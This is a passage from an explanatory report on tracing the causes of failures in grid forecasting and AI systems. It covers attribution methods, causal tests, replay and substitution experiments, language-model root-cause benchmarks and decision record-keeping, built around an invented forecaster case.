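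The scores also depend on how the tool fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. If it varies temperature and month independently, for example, it will run the model on cases such as 95°F in January, where the model's output means little. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in these inputs, and no version was best on every technical measure.

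Even exact scores can mislead. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a tiny model as an example:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the first input is 1, which makes the output 1 whatever the second input is. The average output is 0.75 when neither input is fixed, 1 when only the first is fixed, 1.25 when only the second is fixed, and 1 when both are fixed. Fixing the first input therefore adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is fixed second. SHAP averages the two changes, so the first input scores 0 even though it is the only one that matters in this row. Fixing the second input adds 0.5 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, so it scores 0.25.

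The arithmetic is correct, but it averages over situations that didn't occur, and an investigator wants to know what determined the output in the situation that did. Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores based on which inputs are enough to guarantee the output. Their example proves that such a reversal can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens in a load forecaster.

### Whether attributions help people find faults

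Feature attribution has a good reputation for exposing shortcuts, in which a model relies on an accidental feature of its training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly found hidden faults in models with high accuracy scores. These faults had not lowered the scores because the test data contained the same accidental feature.

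Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give a reason to doubt some of those successes. They trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, using three sets of pictures. In the first set, a faint watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures in which the watermark no longer helped tell the animals apart. But all five attribution methods, including a form of SHAP, highlighted the watermark for all three groups of networks. The methods were responding mostly to the watermark's sharp edges, so the highlighting was almost no evidence that a network relied on it.

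A test on sound recordings went better. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), the researchers planted coughs in the training data of a model that recognizes emotions in speech. In a sample recording, their attribution method picked out the cough as the most important part. For a model trained on clean data, it picked out the word "great" in the same recording and gave the cough only a little weight. Comparing the two models gives much stronger evidence than the highlighted cough alone. A utility can make the same comparison if it still has a model from before the suspected fault.

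An attribution is also useful only if the person reading it can interpret it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wavy curves similar in format to a utility's load data. A heatmap marked the part of each curve that determined how a simulated AI classified it. The AI chose class A if that part contained a peak and class B if it contained a valley. With completely correct heatmaps, participants predicted the AI's choice 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and only 14 of 51 could name the rule afterward. When the heatmap overlapped the right part by only 70 percent, participants were right 54 percent of the time, yet 40 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. A trained investigator would probably do better, since most participants spent only about 12 minutes on the study, but wouldn't know whether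 the heatmap was correct.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a large experiment with image models in which none of the attribution methods tested helped people understand the cases where a model failed. The likely reason it gives is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not what the model detected there.

Professionals don't necessarily do better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including fraud analysts. None of the eight versions of Shapley values made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, but three clearly made reviewers more confident. The reviewers were judging cases, not looking for faults in the model, though judging a case well includes noticing when the model is wrong. In a control room, an explanation that makes operators more confident but no more accurate is worse than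 no explanation.

Other explanations have helped. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two earlier experiments and found that explanations improved people's ability to spot deceptive text but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations added little to what people already knew. An operator likewise learns nothing from an explanation that cold weather raised the forecast. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), non-experts got better at recognizing wrong predictions when they saw well-chosen similar cases. A utility could similarly show operators the five past evenings most like the coming one, with the load on each.

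There is little further evidence because few researchers test their claims about explainability with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 0.7 percent of explainable AI papers had done so. For now, an investigator can reasonably treat an attribution as a list of possible causes, and test each one by changing that input and running the model again.

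### The but-for test and where it breaks

That confirmation is an example of the but-for test, which lawyers also use. Under this test, a condition is a cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened without that condition.

The forecast error was a cause, because a forecast of 5,150 MW plus the usual 5 percent reserve would have covered demand on the cold evening. The size of the reserve was also a cause, because a reserve of 8 percent on the actual forecast would have covered it. The cold and the electric heaters that customers had bought over the years were causes too. The test counts many things as causes, but it is correct to count each of these.

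The but-for test fails when either of two conditions would have caused the problem alone. In the previous section, a feeder had 3 MW to spare and two charging companies each raised their limit by 3 MW. Each increase was a but-for cause, because the feeder would have held without it. If each company instead raises its limit by 4 MW, either increase alone would overload the feeder. Neither increase then passes the test, although nothing else overloaded the feeder. A utility has the same difficulty if it makes two changes to a forecasting system on one night and either alone would have spoiled the forecast.

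Software tools that use a but-for test have the same weakness. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested this approach by planting triggers in the inputs of a decision model, then removing one piece of the input at a time. The method always found the trigger if there was only one, but when either of two triggers was enough on its own, only 64 percent of the pieces it ranked highest were triggers. A variant of SHAP reached 99 percent. Shapley values handle this case because they are calculated by adding the pieces in different orders. Whichever trigger comes first gets the credit, so each gets half on average.

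### Halpern and Pearl's repair

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl worked out a more general repair in 2001 and revised it in 2005. They ask whether the failure would have depended on a condition if something else had been different. In outline, a condition is a cause if it meets three requirements:

1. The condition and the failure both occurred.
2. There is some way to set the other conditions so that the failure happens with this condition and doesn't happen without it.
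3. The condition has no superfluous parts.

If the second company had left its limit alone, the feeder would have tripped with the first company's extra 4 MW and held without it, so the first company's increase is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second's. Under further restrictions on the second requirement, a backup that never acted doesn't count as a cause. Halpern's 2015 version allows investigators to hold other conditions only at their actual values. Under that version, the two increases together are the cause, and each is a part of it.

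The method also helps when one event causes an outcome that another would otherwise have caused later. In Virginia in July 2024, counters in the data centers triggered a disconnection from the grid at the third voltage dip. Without that dip, a later one might have brought the count to three within the minute and disconnected the same load slightly later. The third dip might then fail the but-for test, even though it caused the disconnection. An investigator using Halpern and Pearl's method can hold fixed the fact that no later dip set off the counters, and the third dip then counts as a cause.

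Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of responsibility in 2004. A condition's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other conditions an investigator has to change before the failure depends on that condition. Each company's increase gets 1/2. On the invented island, 20,000 batteries raised the frequency by 0.25 Hz, and 16,000 would have raised it by exactly the permitted 0.2 Hz. To make the violation depend on one battery, an investigator has to imagine 3,999 others switched off. Each battery's responsibility is therefore 1/4,000, whereas the but-for test would have cleared them all.

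Halpern and Pearl's method requires a causal model, meaning a list of conditions and equations for how each depends on the others. One equation is enough for the feeder, which trips if the increases add up to more than 3 MW. For a grid with several learned models, investigators would need a simulation or a replay for every imagined change. They can also reach different answers if they start with different lists. If they leave the reserve rule off the list for the cold evening, they can't identify it as a cause with this method.

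### The search for one root cause

None of these tests identifies a single cause. Many organizations want one anyway, which Leveson considers a mistake. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of course slides on her method, warns of "root cause seduction," in which assuming that a root cause exists gives people an illusion of control. They usually settle on an operator's error or a technical fault and fix it without changing the process that produced it, so the same accident happens again.

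Her alternative, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), is the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened. On the cold evening, it would go roughly like this:

1. Define the loss and the constraint that failed. Both are the same as in the earlier STPA example.
2. Draw the control structure. The vendor supplies a model, planners set a reserve rule, operators line up plants, and managers oversee all of them.
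3. For each part, ask what it was responsible for, what it did and why that made sense at the time. The vendor had promised an average error of 2 percent and delivered it. The planners saw only that average, so a 5 percent reserve looked ample. The operators saw green indicators.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole. Nobody was sending the planners the largest forecast errors.

The last finding is the most valuable, and an investigator who stopped at "the forecast was wrong" would have missed it. CAST takes much more work than filling in a form. But *Root Cause Analysis?*, an Entropic Thoughts blog summary of Leveson's 2019 handbook on the method, argues that an organization can learn more by analyzing fewer accidents in greater depth.

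Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems have many defenses, so it takes several faults together to cause an accident, and naming a root cause is therefore fundamentally wrong. He thought that choosing one cause reflects a social need to blame something specific. Dekker (2017) similarly describes the factors in an accident as "each necessary and only jointly sufficient" in *The Field Guide*. A 2019 paper in the Loss Prevention Bulletin, an industrial safety journal, criticizes the whole practice of reasoning backward from effects to causes as giving "a false sense of comfort."

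Cook and Dekker's description fits the cold evening, where the forecast error, the small reserve and the cold were all necessary. It doesn't fit the feeder with two increases of 4 MW, where either increase was sufficient and so neither was necessary. Where the description does fit, removing any one factor would have prevented the accident, so an organization can prevent an exact repeat without finding the true root cause.

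### Deciding what to fix

A utility with a limited budget still has to decide what to change first. The safety consultancy Human Reliability argues in *Beyond "root cause: human error"* (2026) that investigators don't always have to find the deepest cause, but that deeper causes offer more ways to intervene and longer-lasting fixes. Its example is a 2016 chemical release in Atchison, Kansas, which affected 11,000 people after a road tanker was connected to the wrong point. Telling drivers to be more careful would address the slip but not the conditions that turned it into an emergency, such as respirators that were locked away.

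In the cold-evening case, the utility could have the vendor retrain the model on more cold weather, which might prevent the same error but wouldn't help in a heat wave. It could raise the reserve from 5 to 8 percent, which would cover errors of that size from any source, but the utility would pay for about 150 MW of extra capacity on every similar evening. Or it could send its planners a monthly list of the largest forecast errors, which costs almost nothing and might expose the next weakness early, but only if the planners act on it. A sensible utility would probably start the list at once and hold the larger reserve only on evenings when the forecast is unusually uncertain.

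Much of the disagreement goes away if "root cause" just means the contributing cause that the utility decides to correct. CAST also ends in recommendations, and someone has to rank them. Cook's objection still applies to an investigation that presents this choice as a discovery, because the choice affects who pays and who takes the blame. A utility can blame its vendor by naming the model as the root cause, while the vendor can name the reserve rule and blame the utility. Investigators can make the choice easier to challenge by listing every contributing cause they found, the cost of correcting each one, and their reason for putting one first.

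## How investigators trace the cause

In this invented case, Forecaster B underpredicts demand by 200 MW in each of four evening hours. The shortfall exceeds the utility's reserve by 50 MW, so customers lose power, but B's monitors show normal operation. Investigators have to find out why the forecasts go wrong at that time of day, and they would follow much the same steps after a real failure. They first protect the grid and preserve the evidence, because later experiments can't recover overwritten data.

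### Securing the grid and the evidence

The operators withdraw B and move to the fallback, a simple method that takes the load from the same day last week and adjusts it for temperature. B keeps running so the investigators can keep tracking its errors, but nobody acts on its forecasts. If the fallback forecasts the evenings well, the investigators can rule out causes that would affect any forecast, such as factories whose demand has become erratic. This test only works if the fallback uses different data from B. If it relied on the same faulty readings, it could fail in the same way, and the investigators might wrongly conclude that the load had become unpredictable.

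Before anyone restarts a server or retrains the model, engineers copy the model, the code around it, its settings, its logs and the data it received. Many programs delete old logs automatically, and a nightly retraining would replace the model. The copies also prevent later disputes about whether investigators tested the system that failed.

Next, investigators align the timestamps from different systems. Systems may differ in whether they record local time or Coordinated Universal Time, and in whether they label an hour by its start or its end. A one-hour shift can make a good forecast for 6 p.m. look like a bad one for 7 p.m. Investigators can look for an event that every system recorded, such as a line disconnecting, and shift the timestamps until the times for that event match. They can then rule out any suspected cause that came after its effect.

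On the aligned timeline, B's evening errors begin the day after an overnight update in which the utility installed both a retrained model and a new filter for household meter readings. Investigators can't tell from the timing alone whether the model, the filter or both caused the errors. If the utility had installed them a week apart, the errors would have begun with the second, and investigators might have blamed only that one.

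### Following the data from the grid to the model

The investigators next work out what physically happened from measurements that B's software neither uses nor alters. Power-plant meters show that every plant delivered what the dispatch software had scheduled, which rules out a lost generator. Substation meters and the list of disconnected customers confirm that the shortage was real, which rules out a faulty display.

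The substation meters recorded only the 3,950 MW that the utility supplied, so the investigators have to add the load that the disconnected customers would have drawn, which they estimate at 50 MW. That puts demand at about 4,000 MW, and B's forecast of 3,800 MW was therefore about 200 MW too low. Using the meter readings alone would understate the error as 150 MW.

To check the telemetry, engineers compare readings stored in a sample of household meters with the readings that reached the utility. They look for gaps, wrong units and values that never change. A match rules out a communication fault but not a bad meter, which would store and send the same wrong number. To check for bad meters, they can add up the readings on a street and compare the total with the reading from the meter on the transformer that supplies it.

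They then compare the data the model received with the actual load and find that the two differ. Suppose a street has ten homes with car chargers. At 7 p.m., four homes are charging cars and draw 9 kW each, while the other six draw 2 kW each, for an average of 4.8 kW. The new filter discards any reading above 8 kW as a meter error, so the model receives an average of 2 kW. This mismatch rules out the possibility that the model misjudged correct data.

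*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a real fault of this kind, in which a team at an online retailer noticed after a few months that one of its filters had been excluding a quarter of its data.

The investigators can't yet blame the filter, because they don't know how much the wrong input matters to the model. If the model hardly uses that input, the error does little harm.

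### Replay and substitution tests

In a replay, engineers run the preserved version of the system on the inputs it received at the time. B again returns 3,800 MW for each evening hour. That makes a random fluctuation in the output very unlikely and rules out an unrecorded manual change. A different result would have meant the records were incomplete.

A substitution test is a replay with one part exchanged for a known alternative. With two models and two filters, there are four combinations:

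| Model | Filter | Mean under-forecast in the four evening hours |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 40 MW |
| New | Old | 50 MW |
| Old | New | 60 MW |
| New | New | 200 MW |

The under-forecast rose by 160 MW, from 40 to 200. The new model alone accounts for 10 MW of that and the new filter alone for 20 MW, so neither explains the rise. The other 130 MW appears only when the utility uses both:

200 − 50 − 60 + 40 = 130 MW

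The utility had retrained the model on archived readings from before the filter existed. In that data, high readings from homes that charge cars predicted a high evening peak, and the new model came to rely on them. The old model relied mostly on temperature and time of day, so it lost little accuracy when the filter removed those readings.

An engineer who added each change separately to the old system would have concluded that neither caused the error. Undoing each change separately in the failing system implicates both, because undoing either one removes most of the error. But undoing changes separately can also miss causes. When the two charging companies each raised their limit by 4 MW, undoing only one increase would not have fixed the problem, while adding each increase separately to the old system would have identified both as causes.

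It is worth testing each change in both directions, by adding it alone to the old system and by removing it alone from the new one. For an update with ten changes, this takes 20 replays besides those of the complete old and new systems, whereas trying every combination takes 1,024. The 20 replays can still miss failures caused by more complex combinations of changes.

### Dividing the error between two changes

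Managers may still ask how much of the 160 MW is due to each change. A Shapley split, the calculation behind SHAP scores, averages each change's effect over the two possible orders:

filter = [(60 − 40) + (200 − 50)] / 2 = (20 + 150) / 2 = 85 MW

model = [(50 − 40) + (200 − 60)] / 2 = (10 + 140) / 2 = 75 MW

Each change gets its separate effect plus half of the 130 MW from the combination. The even split is a convention, and the replays don't show that half of the combined effect belongs to the filter.

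The split also doesn't predict how much a correction would reduce the error. Restoring the old filter would reduce it by 150 MW, not 85, and restoring the old model would reduce it by 140 MW, not 75. Either correction alone would bring the error well within the reserve, so customers would keep their power.

The result also depends on what the investigators measure. At the prices used earlier for B's errors, $60 per MWh within the reserve and $5,000 per MWh beyond it, the four combinations cost $2,400, $3,000, $3,600 and $259,000 an hour if every hour has the mean error. Splitting the increase attributes $128,600 to the filter and $128,000 to the model. The shares are nearly equal because almost all of the cost comes from running out of reserve, which happens only with both changes.

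The split also doesn't show which change to call the root cause, meaning the one to correct. The filter may be useful because it removes readings from broken meters, and the new model may be better in the mornings. The calculation leaves out conditions that the investigators didn't vary, such as the fact that nobody tested the two changes together.

### Confirming the cause and correcting it

The investigators' explanation so far fits four hours, and they can test it by reproducing the failure. They take data from an evening before the update, when the old system's forecast was accurate, and run it through the new model and filter. The forecast should come out about 200 MW too low. If it does, that rules out a coincidence peculiar to the original evening.

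For a more precise test, investigators can keep the new model and the old filter but delete by hand the readings above 8 kW from homes with car chargers. If the under-forecast rises from 50 to 200 MW, the loss of those readings explains the failure, and the investigators can rule out other changes in the filter update. After the 2003 blackout, GE Energy's team likewise reproduced the alarm program's stall.

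The utility can now raise the filter's threshold above what any house could reach, so that the filter still removes impossible readings. It could also retrain the model on filtered data, but that data leaves out the charging that drives the evening peak. B should run alongside the fallback for a while before operators rely on B again.

How long to watch depends on how often the failure occurred. B failed every evening, so a week of good forecasts would be convincing. If a failure occurs independently on one evening in 30, the chance of 30 clean evenings with the fault still present is (29/30)³⁰, or 36 percent. About 90 clean evenings would reduce that chance to 5 percent. Even then, the watch rules out only causes that act about that often.

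### How machine-learning teams trace faults in practice

Real investigations are often less orderly. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who build or oversee machine-learning systems at six organizations. They asked participants to describe actual incidents, including how each was discovered and how they found its cause. The organizations were in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail, and none was a utility. But the main kind of failure was problems with data, which came up in six of the seven sessions, and a utility's forecasting system depends on data just as heavily.

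In five sessions, participants had no systematic overview of how data moved through their systems, so they traced faults by hand and from memory. One team had "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change several processing stages earlier, where source data entered the system. Another team had an automatically generated graph of its data flows. When the number of samples dropped, the team went through the filters on the graph and quickly found the one responsible.

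Most of the necessary facts were available somewhere. Teams kept versions of their code and settings, but one participant said nobody automatically matched those versions with sudden shifts in the data. In B's case, automatic matching would have shown within minutes that the errors began with the overnight update.

Comparing groups of customers can also narrow the search. One team found that its predictions had shifted for every group, though in different ways, which suggested an internal fault rather than a change in customers' behavior. In fact, a system supplying its data had failed. B's investigators could compare neighborhoods with many car chargers to those with few. Finding most of the errors in the first group would give them a strong clue before they ran any replays.

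When someone acts on a model's warning, investigators can't observe what would have happened otherwise. One team gets this evidence by deliberately not acting on the model's predictions in a small share of cases. Other teams couldn't do this because of regulation or the consequences of a wrong decision. A utility would have the same difficulty, because it can't leave a neighborhood short of power to find out whether a warning was right.

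Leest and colleagues relied on what people told them and didn't check dashboards or incident records. Seven groups are also too few to estimate how common each practice is. Still, the two-week search and the quick one suggest that it helps to have a map of the data flows before a failure.

### Telling faults from attacks

An intruder who altered meter data could cause the same shortage as B's filter. Investigators need to know which one caused it, because restoring the old software won't keep an intruder out. Analysts at companies that manage solar panels and batteries now combine physical measurements with software records largely by hand. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs and Physical Measurements* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to automate part of that work.

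Their method compares three records of the same value: the measurement stored in the field, the network packet that carried it and the log of the application that used it. In simplified form, it draws these conclusions:

| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All three agree, the value is unusual, and the program processes it as expected | Equipment fault |
| The packet and the log agree with each other but not with the field measurement | Someone altered the data on the way |
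| The value changes unexpectedly inside the program | Someone corrupted the program's memory |

To check for unexpected changes, the analysis software starts at the variable that holds the suspicious measurement. It traces backward to where the program obtained the value and forward to the command the program sends to equipment. In the first case study, this produced a graph of 57 program elements, which the analysis software reduced to 41. An analyst then picks the paths that matter for the incident and judges the result.

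Ahsan and colleagues tried this on five cases, using a public control application and event records they had made up. The analyst reached the right conclusion in four of them. In one of those four, the field measurement was about 1.16 million, but the packet and the log both had 1.43 million, so the analyst concluded that someone had injected false data.

The fifth case started with a real equipment fault, but an attacker also made a small change to the packet. The mismatch pointed to an attack and hid the fault. Part of the error came from looking for a single cause.

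Five constructed cases show that the method can work, but Ahsan and colleagues have not yet measured its accuracy on a large set of incidents. It could also misidentify the cause. An attacker who falsifies the reading inside the sensor leaves three matching records, which look like an equipment fault, while a gateway that converts units incorrectly produces a mismatch that looks like an attack.

For B, the comparison still rules out tampering on the network, because the household readings match from the meters to the utility's database and change only at the filter. Engineers can't tell by comparing numbers whether the person who wrote the filter made an honest mistake.

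### How well language models find causes

Language models can now do much of the work of tracing failures in software systems. In January 2025, the best entry on Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), a set of 335 failures in three enterprise systems, solved only 11 percent of them. By August 2026, *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 could solve 73 percent of the test cases from the telecom system, 64 percent from the bank and 37 percent from the online market. GPT-5.5 used software that learns diagnostic rules from earlier failures of the same system. The telecom scores differ by multiples of about 9 percentage points, which implies that there were only 11 telecom test cases.

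*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent scores. It tests whether models can name the component that caused a failure, using 90 cases from eight public datasets. Each case has measurements, and most also have logs and records of calls between programs. GPT-6.1 Sol, using the general coding tool Codex, got it right on the first answer in 87 percent of cases, averaged over three runs. With more reasoning effort it reached 89 percent, at about 26 cents and under five minutes per case. Random guessing would score 5.5 percent.

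Weaker models are less consistent. Three identical runs of GPT-6 Luna with Codex scored 62, 69 and 76 percent, so a utility shouldn't choose a tool based on one run.

Bi and colleagues also found that models did better when they could choose what to examine. On three mid-priced models, simple tools that left the choice to the model averaged 65 to 77 percent, while five published agents with built-in investigation procedures averaged 16 to 53 percent. In one case, an inventory service had stopped receiving requests and so produced no errors, while the shopping-cart service that depended on it produced many. An agent whose chosen procedure had no step for reading logs wrongly blamed the cart service. Codex compared the services, found that traffic to the inventory service had stopped, and correctly identified that service as the cause.

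In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) removed a fixed five-step procedure from their model's instructions, and the model solved 22 cases instead of 11, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Adding rules learned from failures in one installation of a system raised the share of cases solved in a second installation from 14 to 36 percent, and this difference remained significant after correction. Knowledge of the particular system seems to help more than a general procedure. Human investigators therefore also have reason to treat their own sequence of steps as a default, and to return to earlier steps when the evidence calls for it.

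*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) contains the closest match to B's filter. It tests whether models can find faults planted in data systems. In its main example, a program uses the previous day's exchange rates, so a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 69 percent of the planted faults, and seven leading commercial models averaged 48 percent. Accuracy fell as more processing stages separated the fault from the symptom.

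Kwok and colleagues also checked whether models had looked at the evidence. On average, 18 percent of a model's correct answers came after it had examined less than half of the path from cause to symptom. All of these answers were for faults that produced an explicit error, and the error message may have revealed the cause. For all 105 correct answers on silent faults, the models had examined at least half of the path.

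Naming the right component is easier than explaining the failure. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 5,000 investigations by AI agents and found that agents could correctly name the source of a fault but misidentify how it had spread. In one failed investigation, the agent reached the faulty service, didn't look at its measurements and blamed another service that the fault had spread to. Adding a step that ties claims to evidence and another that verifies the diagnosis raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35 percentage points.

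A model also needs more than a written description of the incident to find the cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that models working from incident reports often invented plausible causes or repeated the symptoms. One model blamed failed file uploads on a generic backend problem, when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. In *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) note that engineers rarely rely on logs alone; they compare them with measurements, past incidents and configurations.

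These scores probably overstate how well a model would do on B. Bi and colleagues excluded cases with several faults and cases in which they could find no evidence of the fault. Kwok and colleagues planted one fault at a time, but B's failure comes from two changes that are nearly harmless separately. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that overall scores also conceal differences between systems. One example is the gap between 73 percent for the telecom system and 37 percent for the market.

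*ITBench-AA* (2026), which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis developed with IBM, is a stricter test. It has 59 incidents in cloud software, and an AI system scores zero for an attempt if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its named causes that are correct. On B's failure, naming only the filter would score zero, naming the filter and the model would score 1, and adding a weather feed that played no part would reduce that to two-thirds.

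The best score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* leaderboard was 47 percent in May 2026 and has since risen to 56 percent, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer investigations didn't always score higher. In May, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30 percent, because models that kept searching tended to also list symptoms as causes.

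All of these benchmarks concern software and data, but grid investigators also have to establish what happened to lines, plants and customers. A utility can still use a model to list possible causes for a few cents, then test each one by replay. This is much safer than accepting the model's first answer, and could save a team weeks of searching by hand.

### Where replay reaches its limits

B returns the same forecast every time, but a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Suppose an outage assistant omits a maintenance request in one answer out of 20. Engineers who replay the question once will probably see a complete answer. They need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the omission, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A substitution test has to compare omission rates, such as 5 in 100 runs with one version and 1 in 100 with another, and a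 difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Vendors can update a model without keeping the old version available. Investigators can then run the same inputs through the current model, but if it gives a good answer, the update may have removed the fault, or the fault may never have been in the model. They can still examine the inputs and the utility's own code if someone kept the records needed for a replay.

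With the old filter, B's new model would have forecast 3,950 MW on average, and with 150 MW of reserve the utility would have had 4,100 MW available for a load of 4,000 MW. The conclusion that nobody would have lost power assumes that the extra plants would have started and that the lines could have carried their output. Engineers can check these assumptions only in a simulation, because they can't replay the events on the grid itself.

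The problem is greater when a system's actions change its own later inputs. On the invented island with 20,000 batteries, different software would have sold less power at 6:00 p.m., which would have changed the frequency and perhaps the next price. The inputs recorded after that sale would no longer match what the different software would have received. Replay is therefore reliable only up to the first action that differs from the original. After that, investigators need a simulated grid that responds to the software's actions.

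Investigators can test the simulation by checking whether it reproduces the actual event before they change anything. If it can't reproduce the observed frequency and power flows, it is a poor guide to what would have happened otherwise. A match makes the simulation more credible, but several different models of the grid may fit the same event and give different results for the alternative. Investigators should therefore report the range of those results instead of one figure.

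## What to record so that a failure can be reconstructed

The investigators who traced Forecaster B's errors could compare the old and new versions only because the utility still had both. If a nightly retraining had overwritten the old model, they would have known that the forecasts were 200 MW too low and that two things had changed, but they could not have shown that the combination of the two changes caused the harm.

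Traceability is the ability to answer five questions after an event:

1. What did the system read?
2. Which version of it ran?
3. What did it put out?
4. Who or what acted on the output?
5. What did the grid then do?

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a similar definition from legal and policy work, in which traceability means being able to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behavior at a given time. That covers the first four questions. A utility also needs to answer the fifth, because the same command can be harmless one evening and damaging the next. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, explains more generally that an action's physical consequences depend on the state of the world at the time, so nobody can judge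 the action from the command alone.

A traceable system can still be opaque. With a complete record of B's forecast, engineers could repeat the calculation and change one thing at a time, even though the record would not explain how a million parameters produced 3,800 MW. Conversely, a formula that anyone can read is untraceable if nobody knows which numbers went into it.

### A record for one decision

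Recording the answers to the five questions takes about nine fields. Here is an invented record of B's forecast for 7 to 8 p.m. on the first evening after the overnight update.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Synchronized time | January 13; inputs closed 2:55:00 p.m., forecast issued 3:00:04 p.m.; all clocks within 0.1 seconds of Coordinated Universal Time |
| Inputs as received | 5,000 values with quality flags, including household readings from Maple Street for 7 p.m. the day before: average 4.8 kW, all ten flagged good |
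| Data processing | Filter version 2, in use since January 13; discarded four Maple Street readings above 8 kW; average passed to the model 2.0 kW |
| Model and settings | Version 15, trained on readings from filter version 1; no random element |
| Output and confidence | 3,800 MW; 90 percent range 3,720 to 3,880 MW |
| Limits applied | Permitted range 2,500 to 5,500 MW; forecast unchanged |
| Operator | Shift supervisor accepted at 3:12 p.m.; reason: ordinary weather |
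| Command sent | Dispatch schedule for 3,800 MW plus 150 MW of reserve, 3:15 p.m. |
| Measured result | 3,950 MW supplied; about 50 MW of customers disconnected (estimate) |

An engineer who read this the next morning would see that the filter had discarded four readings that the telemetry system had flagged as good, and that the model had learned from data from version 1 of the filter but was now receiving data from version 2. This is provenance, the record of where data, a model or a decision came from and what people or programs did to it. Neither clue proves the cause, so the engineer would still need to run replays, but could use both clues to decide which replays to run first.

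The utility has to save the inputs when B receives them, because the databases keep changing. If an engineer downloads the January 12 meter readings in March, they will include late arrivals and corrections that B never received, and a replay with those might produce a good forecast. The saved copy also has to mark missing readings as missing. If the software fills a gap with zero, the investigator can't tell whether the meter failed or the house used no electricity.

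The limits field needs the value before and after the check. If a controller reduces a battery command from 52 MW to 50 MW, a record of only the 50 MW would not show that the model had issued a command the battery could not carry out.

The operator field can also be misleading. When a forecast goes straight into dispatch software, the entry should read "not reviewed," because an automatic "accepted" would suggest that a person had checked it. Reasons are harder to collect because operators have no time to type in an emergency, but they can choose from a short menu in seconds. In California, two menu entries would be enough to show whether operators had raised a forecast to correct the model or to have spare capacity ready.

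The record must also cover cases in which the system did nothing. Eric Swidey, the founder of a company that offers AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, gives the example of a security tool that reduces 10,000 daily events on a utility's network to 500 alerts. If the tool keeps no record of the other 9,500, the utility can't later show that it was right to dismiss them. At an assumed 1,000 bytes per event, those records would take up 9.5 megabytes a day, which is too little to justify leaving them out.

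Swidey wants vendors to supply the full computational trace of every such decision, recorded as it happens, because an explanation written afterward may be a rationalization. That concern is reasonable, but a repeatable model doesn't need a recorded trace if the utility has kept the exact inputs, version and settings, because engineers can use them to recompute every intermediate number. A trace recorded at the time is more useful when a replay might give a different result, as it can with a language model.

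### What language-model agents need besides

A load forecaster reads a fixed list of numbers. An agent built on a language model reads whatever text its software assembles, and it may search databases or call other programs along the way. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, attributes the difficulty of reproducing AI behavior to data, configurations and policies as well as to models that vary from run to run. An agent's record therefore needs some additional fields:

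- the complete prompt, including the standing instructions that the user doesn't see
- every document the search returned, in the version the model received
- every tool call, with what the agent sent and what came back
- the model's exact version, and the settings that control how much its answers vary

Suppose an operator asks an outage assistant which maintenance requests could limit Path 66 tomorrow, and it lists four of the five. If the record contains the retrieved documents, the investigator can check whether the fifth request was among them. If it was, the model left it out, and the engineers should work on the model or its instructions. If it wasn't, the search failed, and a better model would have made the same mistake. If the record contains only the question and the answer, the investigator can't tell which of these happened.

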